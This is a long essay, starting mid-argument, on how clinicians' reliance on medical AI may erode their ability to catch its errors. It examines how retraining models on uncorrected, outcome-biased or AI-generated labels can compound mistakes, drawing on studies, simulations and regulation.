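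That reading is generous, because without AI the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no loss of accuracy, even though she hadn't noticed the AI's error.

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. They were more common among 320 medical students than among the physicians, and deferential physicians had been less accurate to begin with. This roughly fits the idea that losing skill makes people worse at catching errors, but the way deference was measured partly guarantees the result. A physician of average accuracy who ignored the AI would still get two images that the AI got wrong both wrong 78% of the time (0.885²), and so be counted as deferential.

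The timing of the AI's answer may also matter. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the AI answered before they did. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. The abstract of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, as listed by Stanford University, says that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

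In *Expertise modulates automation bias and sentinel behavior in human-AI collaborative diagnosis*, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 doctors to check newborns' X-rays for free air in the abdomen, a sign that a baby may need urgent surgery. Each doctor read 125 X-rays: 41 alone, 40 with a fairly reliable AI and 44 with an AI that the researchers had deliberately trained on wrong labels. The doctors did not know that there were two AIs.

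| Readers | Accuracy alone | Reliable AI's errors accepted | Bad AI's errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 paediatric radiologists | 90% | 6 of 30 | 21 of 144 |
| 3 neonatologists (specialists in newborns) | 85% | 5 of 15 | 6 of 72 |
| 5 trainee radiologists | 86% | 13 of 25 | 22 of 120 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the reliable AI made trainees complacent and the bad one made experts vigilant. But the two AIs handled different X-rays, and the reliable one was wrong about only five. A good model's remaining mistakes are likely to be on difficult images, and trainees may instead have accepted them because they couldn't read those images either. Whichever explanation is right, the maker would have the same problem, because users would be least likely to report the errors that remain in a good model.

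The trainees and the neonatologists were about equally accurate alone, but the trainees accepted a larger share of both AIs' errors. With only three neonatologists, this could be chance, but it suggests that accuracy without AI may not determine how well someone checks it. The trainees also accepted five of 30 false all-clears from the bad AI, while the two groups of specialists rejected all 54 of theirs, though these counts come from only six X-rays.

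In a simulation that Ashoo describes, junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false information in text written by GPT-4o, and 13% detected none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

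Senior specialists also approve some AI answers that they would reject after seeing an expert's answer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases, then saw expert reference answers and could change their ratings. They withdrew approval in 7.6% of ratings and granted it in 2.6%. Some of those changes may reflect deference to the reference answers. But a surgeon using a language model at work has no reference answer, so the initial approval would stand.

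All of these studies measure automation bias or differences in expertise. None of them tested the same professionals before and after years of working with AI, so they only suggest what a deskilled expert would miss. A trainee is a poor substitute for a specialist who has lost skill. The specialist still knows a great deal of medicine and has probably seen the AI fail, so she might reject an absurd diagnosis as quickly as ever. But she might also trust a program that has worked well for her for eight years more than a newcomer would. The fall from 60% to 30% in the example is invented, and nobody seems to have measured a real one.

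### Who has to report an error?

In the United States, the main official channel for reporting errors by AI medical devices is the FDA's general system for reporting device problems. A manufacturer must file a report, usually within 30 days, when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and such injuries usually to the manufacturer. Individual doctors can report problems but don't have to.

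These rules depend on someone connecting the harm to the device. If an AI and a radiologist both miss a tumour and the patient falls ill two years later, the hospital may regard the illness as the natural course of the disease. Many programs that draft notes or messages are not regulated as medical devices, so the rules do not cover their errors.

The reports that do arrive often contain little information about the AI. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. In 108 of them the problem was potentially related to the AI, and another 148 contained too little information to tell. Such reports also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they don't record how often people used the device without incident or missed an error.

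The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard their output or stop them. The law also says overseers should be aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require anyone to test whether an overseer can still do the task without AI.

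It also requires makers to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner in the gravest cases. An organisation that uses the system must tell the maker immediately if it identifies such an incident. For medical devices, however, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries to patients still fall under the EU's existing rules on devices. A wrong draft that a doctor corrects in time, or one that nobody notices, would ordinarily not count as a serious incident under either law.

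Most of these duties are not yet in force. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment effective July 27 had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices.

In April 2024, the national federation of the state boards that license and discipline American doctors adopted a policy that, as Ashoo quotes it, holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm. The policy acknowledges that physicians may be unable to explain how an AI reached its recommendation, but still calls for them to interpret the output and justify their decisions. The policy guides the state boards but does not bind them.

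Personal responsibility gives doctors a reason to check the AI's output carefully. It could also discourage them from reporting an AI error they have already signed off on, because the report would show that they missed it. A doctor who catches the error before signing can report it without embarrassment, but she has already protected her patient and may see little point in the paperwork.

In *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026) set out the position of the British Society of Echocardiography, whose members examine hearts with ultrasound. They too write that final decisions should stay with health professionals, but they warn that relying on AI may lead those professionals to overlook its errors. To counter deskilling, they recommend education in data literacy, interpreting AI models and quality assurance. That would help someone understand how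 an AI can fail, but a person who can no longer recognise a failing heart valve on a blurry ultrasound also needs practice at reading ultrasounds.

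## Do errors grow when models are retrained on these records?

When a hospital's program misses a faint tumour, the radiologist either corrects the report or signs it unchanged. The program's maker may later train a successor on thousands of these signed reports, including the uncorrected ones. The hospital then installs the successor, and the same radiologists review its readings.

One wrong report among thousands makes little difference. Whether errors build up over several rounds of retraining depends on how many the radiologists remove each time and how many new ones enter the records.

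### A small model of the loop

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate this. Let *e* be the AI's error rate and *c* the share of its errors that professionals correct before the record goes into the archive. Let *n* be the new errors that arise in each round, for instance because the hospital has bought different scanners. If the next model copies every uncorrected error, then

next error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + *n*

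The error rate *e* stops changing when corrections remove as many errors as each round adds. This happens at *e* = *n*/*c*, where *n* is the new error added per round and *c* is the share of old errors that professionals correct. If each round adds 2 percentage points of error, the rate settles at 4% when professionals correct half of the old errors and at 20% when they correct a tenth. Halving the share they correct doubles the final rate.

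| Share of errors corrected | Start | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at half | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Drops at once to a tenth | 4% | 5.6% | 10.6% | 14.4% | 18.1% | 20% |
| Shrinks by a fifth every round | 4% | 4.4% | 7.5% | 13.4% | 30.0% | No ceiling below 100% |

In the last row, professionals rely increasingly on the AI until they correct almost nothing, and each round then adds nearly two percentage points to the error rate. If their corrections declined but levelled off at a quarter of the errors, the error rate would rise gradually and settle at 8%. A maker that retrains once a year would take a decade to complete ten rounds, which leaves time for someone to notice the increase.

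Professionals might also become more careful as the AI gets worse, and the share of its errors they correct would then recover. That is less likely if they have lost the skill of checking and not just the habit.

The formula assumes that each uncorrected error produces one error in the next model, but scattered mistakes may produce fewer and consistent mistakes may produce more. If professionals correct a share *c* of the errors, and each uncorrected error leads to *a* errors in the next model, the error rate settles only when *a*(1 − *c*) is below 1. When professionals correct half of the errors, the rate keeps growing once *a* reaches 2. When they correct a tenth, an *a* of 1.2 is enough.

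### Bias without any mistakes by clinicians

Retraining can also go wrong even if clinicians make no mistakes. Liley and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, studied risk scores, which estimate a patient's chance of a bad outcome so that doctors can prevent it. If doctors prevent the outcome, a new score based on those patients will underestimate the danger.

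In a hypothetical group of 100 similar patients, 50 would become seriously ill without treatment and 10 would with it. The first version of a risk score, developed before anyone used it, correctly puts their risk at 50%. Doctors treat everyone who scores above 30%, so they treat all 100 patients, and 10 fall ill. The maker retrains the score on these results, and the next group of similar patients gets a score of 10%. Doctors now treat none of them, and 50 fall ill. After another retraining the score returns to 50%, and the cycle starts again.

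The swings die down if doctors adjust treatment gradually. Suppose they treat 83 of the 100 patients when the score is 50%, and proportionally fewer when it is lower. About 17 patients fall ill, so the next score is 17%. Doctors treat 28 of the next 100, and 39 fall ill. The score keeps rising and falling by smaller amounts until it settles at 30%, where doctors treat half the patients and 30 in 100 fall ill.

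Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, use the same risks to explain why a stable score is not necessarily a good one. A score of 30% matches these patients' outcomes, so it would pass an accuracy test, but it leads to milder treatment than their untreated risk of 50% calls for. Liley and colleagues analysed repeated updating mathematically and found that scores can either settle or swing between two values.

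Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the argument to a real risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Women with high scores can take aspirin, which lowers the risk. If developers refit the score to those women's records, the features that made them high-risk will look less dangerous than they are.

This differs from deskilling because the records are correct, since the treated patients did stay well, and nobody has lost any skill. More effective doctors make the bias worse, because they prevent more of the outcomes that the score is supposed to predict. Retraining the doctors wouldn't help. The developers need to know what would have happened without the score, which they could learn from a holdout set of patients whom doctors treat without seeing it.

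### How large is this bias?

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations on the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one, a model predicted which intensive-care patients would die. The researchers assumed that 5% of its correct alerts saved the patient, changed those patients' recorded outcomes to survival, and retrained the model. A model's AUROC is the chance that it gives a patient who died a higher score than one who survived, and guessing gives 0.5. After one retraining, the model's AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 if the alerts had changed nothing. Performance roughly levelled off after another round of retraining.

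That is a big drop for such a small effect, and the averted deaths may not account for all of it. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect some patients the model had correctly cleared, and that 1% of these patients would die. If a tenth of all patients would have died anyway, then at the given sensitivity and specificity, neglect changes about 4 outcomes per 1,000 patients, nearly as many as the alerts do. Deaths among patients who looked safe are also especially hard to predict. Vaid and colleagues left the altered outcomes in place when they tested the retrained model, so a patient it rightly flagged, and whom doctors then saved, could count as a false alarm.

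They also found that one model can spoil the data for another. Of 1,074 deaths in the records for a second model, 404 were linked to kidney injury. If half of the correct alerts from a kidney model had worked, 185 of those patients would have survived, but the second model's AUROC would have dropped only from 0.86 to 0.83.

An estimate based on real clinicians is less alarming. Since 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, a program that warns when a patient on a medical ward may be deteriorating. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts and were more likely to act on those they agreed with. The researchers then simulated retraining. In the simulation closest to what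 they had observed, an alert saved the patient about 10% of the time. For CHARTwatch, a single retraining changed the AUROC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over repeated retrainings.

### When a wrong prediction becomes the record

In the cases above, the model was right and the doctors prevented what it predicted. A wrong prediction can also come true because people act on it. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. Doctors who believe the prediction may switch the patient from treatment to palliative care, and if the patient then dies, the prediction looks correct in the record.

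Researchers simulated this retraining with 31,269 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. When the simulated doctors always followed the model, its rate of false alarms rose with each update. In one run the AUC hardly changed even though the model classified more and more patients as dying, because it still ranked them in nearly the same order of risk. A model updated on these corrupted records performed worse than one that was never updated, which itself did much worse than a model updated on clean records.

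The simulation included doctors who sometimes used their own judgement. The less they deferred to the model, the more slowly its false alarms increased. The doctors' own false-alarm rate, which the researchers varied from 1% to 20%, mattered much less. If this is also true in hospitals, doctors who stop thinking independently could damage later models more than doctors who have become somewhat less skilled. But the simulation covered only false alarms, and doctors who become worse at finding tumours would mainly miss more of them.

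In another version, doctors trusted the model less as its false-alarm rate rose, which slowed the decline for one type of model but not for another. This version generously assumed that doctors could learn the model's error rate from clean data, whereas real doctors would have to judge it from records that the model's errors had corrupted.

The same team later named the problem "error amplification", in which a model gets worse after it is updated on data corrupted by its own errors. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) mostly simulated the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a label. When the false-alarm rate started at 20%, large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models because they were better at learning the false labels.

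In one comparison, a model raised false alarms on 20% of negative cases, and people corrected half of these at random. In a second version, a stricter threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 10%, and nobody corrected the labels. Both versions began with about the same number of wrong labels, but the one with human correction held up considerably better. A stricter threshold removes only borderline false alarms, while random corrections also remove some that the model was confident about. A professional who overrules the AI only when it seems unsure would probably lose this advantage.

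Software can't easily correct these errors instead. The researchers tried several methods for finding mislabeled cases in data on incomes and credit risk. On the income data, the methods found random errors better than chance but were worse at finding errors that came from the model. On the credit data, none of them beat chance at finding the model's errors.

These are simulations, but a training experiment has measured how much faulty labels can harm a real model. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, the audit of clinical labels made with GPT-4's help, also trained a language model twice, changing only the labels that determined its rewards. On cases that physicians had answered, the version trained on the replacement labels scored 13.5 percentage points higher than the version trained on the original labels (95% confidence interval 10.6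 to 16.6). The gap may be smaller on typical cases, because the physicians had answered only cases where the two sets of labels differed sharply.

### Models trained on their own output

In the extreme form of the loop, a company trains a model that generates text or images, trains the next model on its output with no people involved, and repeats the process. Researchers call the resulting decline "model collapse". In their review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) report that common patterns become more common with each round, rare ones fade, and the outputs become more alike. In medicine, the rare patterns include many of the most important diseases.

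He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested this with a program that writes reports on chest X-rays. Each generation of the program was trained on the same 9,781 real X-rays, paired only with the previous generation's reports. Over four generations, the share of reports stating that there were no acute findings when the X-ray showed something serious rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The program's vocabulary shrank from 8,186 words to 94, and by the end fewer than 1% of its reports were unique.

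Errors clearly grow in the paper's experiments, but some of the details are unreliable. In one part of the paper, detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82% to 30%, while in another, the program reports a collapsed lung in 95% of all images. The experiments also used mostly small or old models, and nobody corrected a report before the next generation learned from it. This corresponds to setting *c* to zero in the small mathematical model, whereas even a careless radiologist would correct some errors.

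The same researchers tried mixing real reports back in. Larger shares of real data preserved more of the models' vocabulary and medical terms, but generating more synthetic reports did not prevent the decline. With 25% real data, filtering out poor synthetic reports left a text model with 93 distinct words instead of 43, which is still far too few to write a useful report.

Other studies differ on how much fresh human data is enough, partly because they define failure differently. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which models avoided collapse when developers added synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model of the type used to generate images learned a simple artificial pattern. It drifted from the pattern when 10% of each round's data was fresh but stayed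 stable at 90%. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This doesn't contradict the more hopeful results, because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, September 2026), a theoretical paper, argues that retraining safely takes more human data than earlier work implied. It analyses a dataset that grows as each round of retraining adds some of the model's output and some new human data. Earlier work had measured the gap between model and human data in a way that shrinks as the number of possible outputs grows. By that measure, two sources with no outputs in common could be 0.2 apart if there were 100 possible outputs, but only 0.002 apart if there were a million. Marchi and colleagues used a measure that does not shrink in this way and proved that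 a high enough ratio of human to synthetic data keeps the model near a stable state. The required ratio rises steeply as the rarest output becomes rarer.

The theorem gives a sufficient amount of human data, but much less may be enough. If the rarest output makes up 1% of the human data and the model samples at its ordinary setting, the formula requires more than 20,000 human examples for every synthetic one. Yet at that setting, the proof's starting equation implies that any steady ratio of human to synthetic data will eventually bring an accurately trained model back to the human pattern. The paper reports no experiments that would help a developer choose a ratio in between.

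The more serious difficulty is what counts as human data. The proof assumes that it comes from a fixed source, but a radiologist whose judgement has shifted towards the program's is not one. Suppose people label a share *h* of the new records without seeing the AI's answers, and the rest are uncorrected AI output. If these people repeat a share *w* of the AI's errors anyway, the share of old errors removed in each round is

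*c* = *h*(1 − *w*)

If people who repeat none of the AI's errors label half of the records, *c* is 0.5 and the small model's error rate settles at 4%. If the same people repeat 80% of the errors, *c* falls to 0.1 and the error rate climbs towards 20%, even though the company pays for the same amount of human data.

Filtering synthetic data before training on it has the same weakness. Marchi and colleagues note that it depends heavily on how good the checker is. In a hospital, the checker may be the radiologist who has worked with the program for eight years and may have lost some skill as a result.

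### When the loop does little harm

The bias that Liley and colleagues describe disappears if nobody acts on the score, because the score then has no effect on what happens to patients. A silent trial doesn't harm the records for the same reason. But Adam and colleagues point out that it also can't reveal error amplification, which begins only when people start using the model.

Keeping old, clean data helps too. In Adam and colleagues' later simulations, frequent updates did more damage than occasional ones when developers discarded older cases, but not when they kept the original training set and added to it. If a developer starts with 10,000 correct labels and adds 1,000 new ones each round, of which 5% are wrong, then after ten rounds 500 of its 20,000 labels (2.5%) are wrong. If it trained only on the newest records, 5% would be wrong. This protection weakens as new records accumulate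 and the old scans go out of date.

More data can raise a model's overall accuracy even as retraining on its own labels makes a bias worse. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), an image classifier's training set grew from 50,000 pictures to 500,000 over 90 rounds. Its overall accuracy rose by 2.4% when the model labeled 50% of the new pictures and by 1.6% when it labeled 80%. Its tendency to label too many pictures as dogs also grew, faster in the 80% case, but a maker that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed this.

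### Has anyone observed the full loop?

No published study appears to have followed a working system from a measured loss of skill among professionals, through the labels they produced, to a worse successor model. The Polish colonoscopy study measured a drop in doctors' unaided performance, but nobody has reported training a model on their records. Colacci and colleagues observed how real clinicians responded to alerts, but did not measure the clinicians' skill and only simulated the retraining. In the clinical calculation experiment, training on faulty labels produced a worse model, but those labels came from an AI.

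In their simulations, Adam and colleagues either kept doctors' trust in the model constant or reduced it as the model got worse. Neither version includes doctors who lose skill after years of using a model that works well.

The closest example to an observed feedback loop comes from the housing market. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Malik of the Zestimate, the price estimate that the property website Zillow publishes for American homes. Malik found that the model amplified errors in house prices, particularly when it had overestimated them. Buyers and sellers can see the estimate before they agree on a price, and the sale price can then become data for later estimates. This suggests that a model's errors can feed back into its data in a real market, but the case involves no loss of professional skill.

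## Can AI do without skilled human labelers?

If AI becomes better than doctors at reading scans, it may not matter much that doctors have become worse at it. A company that can get a more accurate answer from a machine has little reason to ask a radiologist for a label. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) describes more accurate and comprehensive reading of images, confirmed in randomised trials, as AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far.

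The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors go further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*. They argue that at tasks such as questioning patients, diagnosing them and choosing tests, AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, even those who use AI. They expect the gap to widen, partly because reliance on AI threatens physicians' skills.

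Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists managed 15.9% on a subset of 302. It also cites a study, described in Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026), in which an AI system at the American hospital group Cedars-Sinai recommended the optimal treatment in 77.1% of 461 real cases, compared with 67.1% for physicians. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, also cited in the Medical Economics essay, adding a person improved the results when people were better than the AI but made them worse when the AI was better.

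The essay is about treating patients, but that last finding also matters for labeling. If the AI is better than the radiologist, a developer who pays her to correct its labels may end up with worse labels.

However, nobody can show that an AI is better without knowing the right answers. When Google's AMIE program beat physicians in 159 simulated consultations, the judges were physicians. If such judges had lost skill or picked up an AI's habits, the comparison would be less trustworthy. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of them have a financial interest, since Neal Khosla runs Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

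John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". Ranji raises a more specific objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, citing a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed.

A radiologist who is less accurate than the AI can still be a useful check on it. Suppose the AI is wrong about 5 scans in 100, the radiologist is wrong about 15, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 18 or 19 scans, which include about four of the AI's five errors. A more reliable test of the disputed cases, such as a biopsy, would reveal those four. But if she has come to repeat four of the AI's five errors, testing the disputed cases would reveal only one, even if her overall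 accuracy hadn't changed.

### Waiting for the outcome

A biopsy, a laboratory result or several years of follow-up can show whether a reading was right without relying on the radiologist, although a biopsy relies on a pathologist, and pathologists also work with AI. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 breast cancers found after a screening mammogram had been read as normal. The patients had a history of breast surgery or had clips left from a biopsy. The AI marked the right spot in only three of the 18 cases and gave eight of the mammograms a low risk score. A test that used the original readings as its reference standard would have counted those eight low scores as correct.

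Outcomes take time to arrive. In the Swedish MASAI trial, nearly 106,000 women had either AI-supported breast screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. The first women joined in April 2021, and according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the two-year follow-up was complete only by December 2025. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026, reported results that favoured AI, with a sensitivity of 80.5% compared with 73.8% for the usual method. But a company that released a new version every year would have replaced the tested one several times by then.

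Two years of follow-up may also be too short to reveal every missed cancer. Radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers at screening, but the number that surfaced in the two years after a normal result fell only from 93 to 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might have taken longer than two years to surface, or never surfaced at all. If both methods missed such a cancer, the trial would have counted the woman as healthy.

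Many studies don't follow up the negative results at all. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies and report that only seven checked negative screens against a cancer registry. (Elsewhere the review gives a more favourable count, of eleven studies that included cancers found between screenings.)

### When doctors test only the flagged cases

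Doctors rarely do a biopsy on a patient whose scan looks normal, so some tumours never reach the records. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, and an AI flags 80 of them along with 50 healthy people. If doctors do biopsies only on the flagged patients, they find 80 tumours, and the AI's sensitivity appears to be 100% because the 20 tumours it missed are not in the data. If doctors also did biopsies on a random tenth of the 870 unflagged patients, they would expect to find two tumours, which would suggest that the AI missed about 20 and that its sensitivity is about 80%.

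*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) works through a real example in which 2,688 patients had a heart scan called a thallium test. Only 471 of them went on to angiography, an invasive examination that shows whether the heart's arteries are narrowed.

| Scan result | Patients | Had angiography | Disease found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 |
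| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 |

The scan was positive for 195 of the 200 patients with confirmed disease, which gives a sensitivity of 97.5%. The other 5 were among the 44 patients with a negative scan who were tested for the disease. If untested patients had the disease at the same rate as tested patients with the same scan result, about 144 of the 1,265 patients with a negative scan had it, as did about 650 of the 1,423 with a positive scan. The sensitivity would then be 650 out of 794, or 82%.

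That estimate depends heavily on five patients. It also assumes that, among people with the same scan result, doctors were no more likely to send the sicker ones for angiography. A method that drops this assumption gives a sensitivity of 71%. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* found the same type of bias in studies of thyroid nodules, because laboratories could usually confirm a diagnosis only for nodules that surgeons had removed.

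A model trained only on patients whom doctors chose to test can also rank untested patients' risk in the wrong order. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram which patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. The training data came from patients whom doctors had selected for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive procedure that reveals blocked arteries. Among such patients, the models had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Among untested patients, their AUROC for predicting a serious cardiac event within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, which means they tended to give higher scores to patients who did not have one.

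Schubert and colleagues trace this to the doctors' choices. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets the procedure only if something else is worrying, such as her symptoms or a blood test. Invented numbers show the effect:

| ECG | Patients | With disease | Tested | Disease among tested | Disease among untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks normal | 1,000 | 50 | 80 (40 with disease) | 50% | 1% |
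| Looks abnormal | 1,000 | 300 | 900 (280 with disease) | 31% | 20% |

A model that sees only the tested patients learns that a normal ECG is the more dangerous kind. In general,

odds of disease among tested patients = odds among all patients × *a*/*b*

where *a* is the share of diseased patients whom doctors test and *b* is the share of healthy patients whom they test. For the normal ECGs above, *a* is 80% and *b* is about 4%, so testing raises the odds nineteenfold.

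Performance among untested patients depended heavily on the disease used for training. Models trained to detect heart attacks kept an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31, worse than chance. Selection may not explain the whole reversal, since some untested patients may have been too frail for the procedure and at high risk because of their frailty.

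Outcome labels, such as biopsy results, still depend on clinical skill, because someone has to suspect a disease before anyone tests for it. If doctors become worse at suspecting disease, or order tests only when an AI tells them to, the biopsy results as a whole will be misleading, even if each one is accurate.

### Archives from before AI

Labels that radiologists made before they worked with AI are not influenced by it. If the archive also records what happened to the patients, an AI maker can use those outcomes without waiting for them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a British test that used mammograms mainly from 2016, with up to 39 months of follow-up. Local databases were missing some of the cancers found between screenings, so the researchers first had to add known cases until each centre matched its rate in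 the national records. They also replaced women whose images had already been used to train or test the AI.

Such archives go out of date. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of mammography AI, covers studies of women screened between 2008 and 2018, and the machines it lists came from only two manufacturers. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* compared several ways the data used to set up an AI can differ from the data it later reads, and found that differences in equipment manufacturer had the largest effect.

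The date AI arrived is not always clear either. The mammography experiment that Cabitza and colleagues cited in 2017 already involved software that marked suspicious areas. A developer who wants labels made without such help would need to know what each reader had on screen, and old records may not show this.

### One AI labeling for another

Froomkin and colleagues describe a way to update labels for new equipment without asking experts to label again. A clinic photographs the same patch of skin twice, once with its old camera and once with a sharper one. The old AI diagnoses the old photograph, and the maker uses that diagnosis to label the sharper photograph. With many photographs labeled this way, a new AI can learn to read the sharper images.

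The method needs many patients to go through both procedures. For skin photographs, the main difficulty is organising this, but a second MRI scan is expensive, and a second X-ray or CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation. The volunteers must also resemble the wider population. Froomkin and colleagues conclude that the method won't work for radiology.

Labeling new photographs with the old AI's diagnoses also passes on the old AI's errors. If a melanoma is too small for the old camera to show, the old AI will miss it, and the new photograph will be labeled "healthy" even though the melanoma is now visible. Finding such melanomas may have been the reason for buying the sharper camera.

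The same difficulty arises when developers use one AI's answers to test another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) scored language models on multiple-choice questions, using another model's answers as the key. Mistakes that matched the key counted as correct, as they do with human labels, so models weaker than the one that supplied the key looked better than they were. Stronger models looked worse than they were, so a developer that uses its current model to test a better successor is likely to underestimate the improvement.

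### Do different models make different mistakes?

Recent evidence suggests that AI models often fail on the same cases, which limits how well they can check one another. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies.

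Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

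Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges *ρ* was 0.56, so they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the 92% average for a single judge.

Some of the shared "mistakes" may be errors in the answer key, since three accurate judges who all reject a wrong label would appear to fail together. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed the result for a group of ten weaker judges, but such errors could matter more for the strongest models, which make few mistakes of their own. Checking this would require someone who can tell whether the key or the models are right.

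The pattern also appears when the correct answer comes from what actually happened to the patient. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics. All seven failed 11 of the 32, and they all missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray. In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. The researchers picked cases they expected AI to get wrong, so these figures are weak evidence of how AI performs on ordinary patients. But a second opinion would be most valuable in hard cases.

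Shared errors limit how much accuracy can be gained by having models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (2026) found that four models all missed the lung nodule in 50.5% of cases, compared with 38.4% expected from independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found overlapping errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge.

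Using a greater variety of models does help somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the group became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Disagreement can also point to cases that need an expert. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), two models that read chest X-rays often disagreed about subtle findings, such as early clouding of a lung, and the paper recommends sending such cases to radiologists. Radiologists then have fewer cases to label, but these are the ones where a loss of skill would probably do the most damage.

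### Answers that a machine can check

Some tasks need no expert labels because a fixed rule determines whether an answer is right. Froomkin and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It needed no examples from human players because the rules of the game determine who has won. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify that every step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. A proof that passes is sound even if no mathematician could have found it, but people still need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

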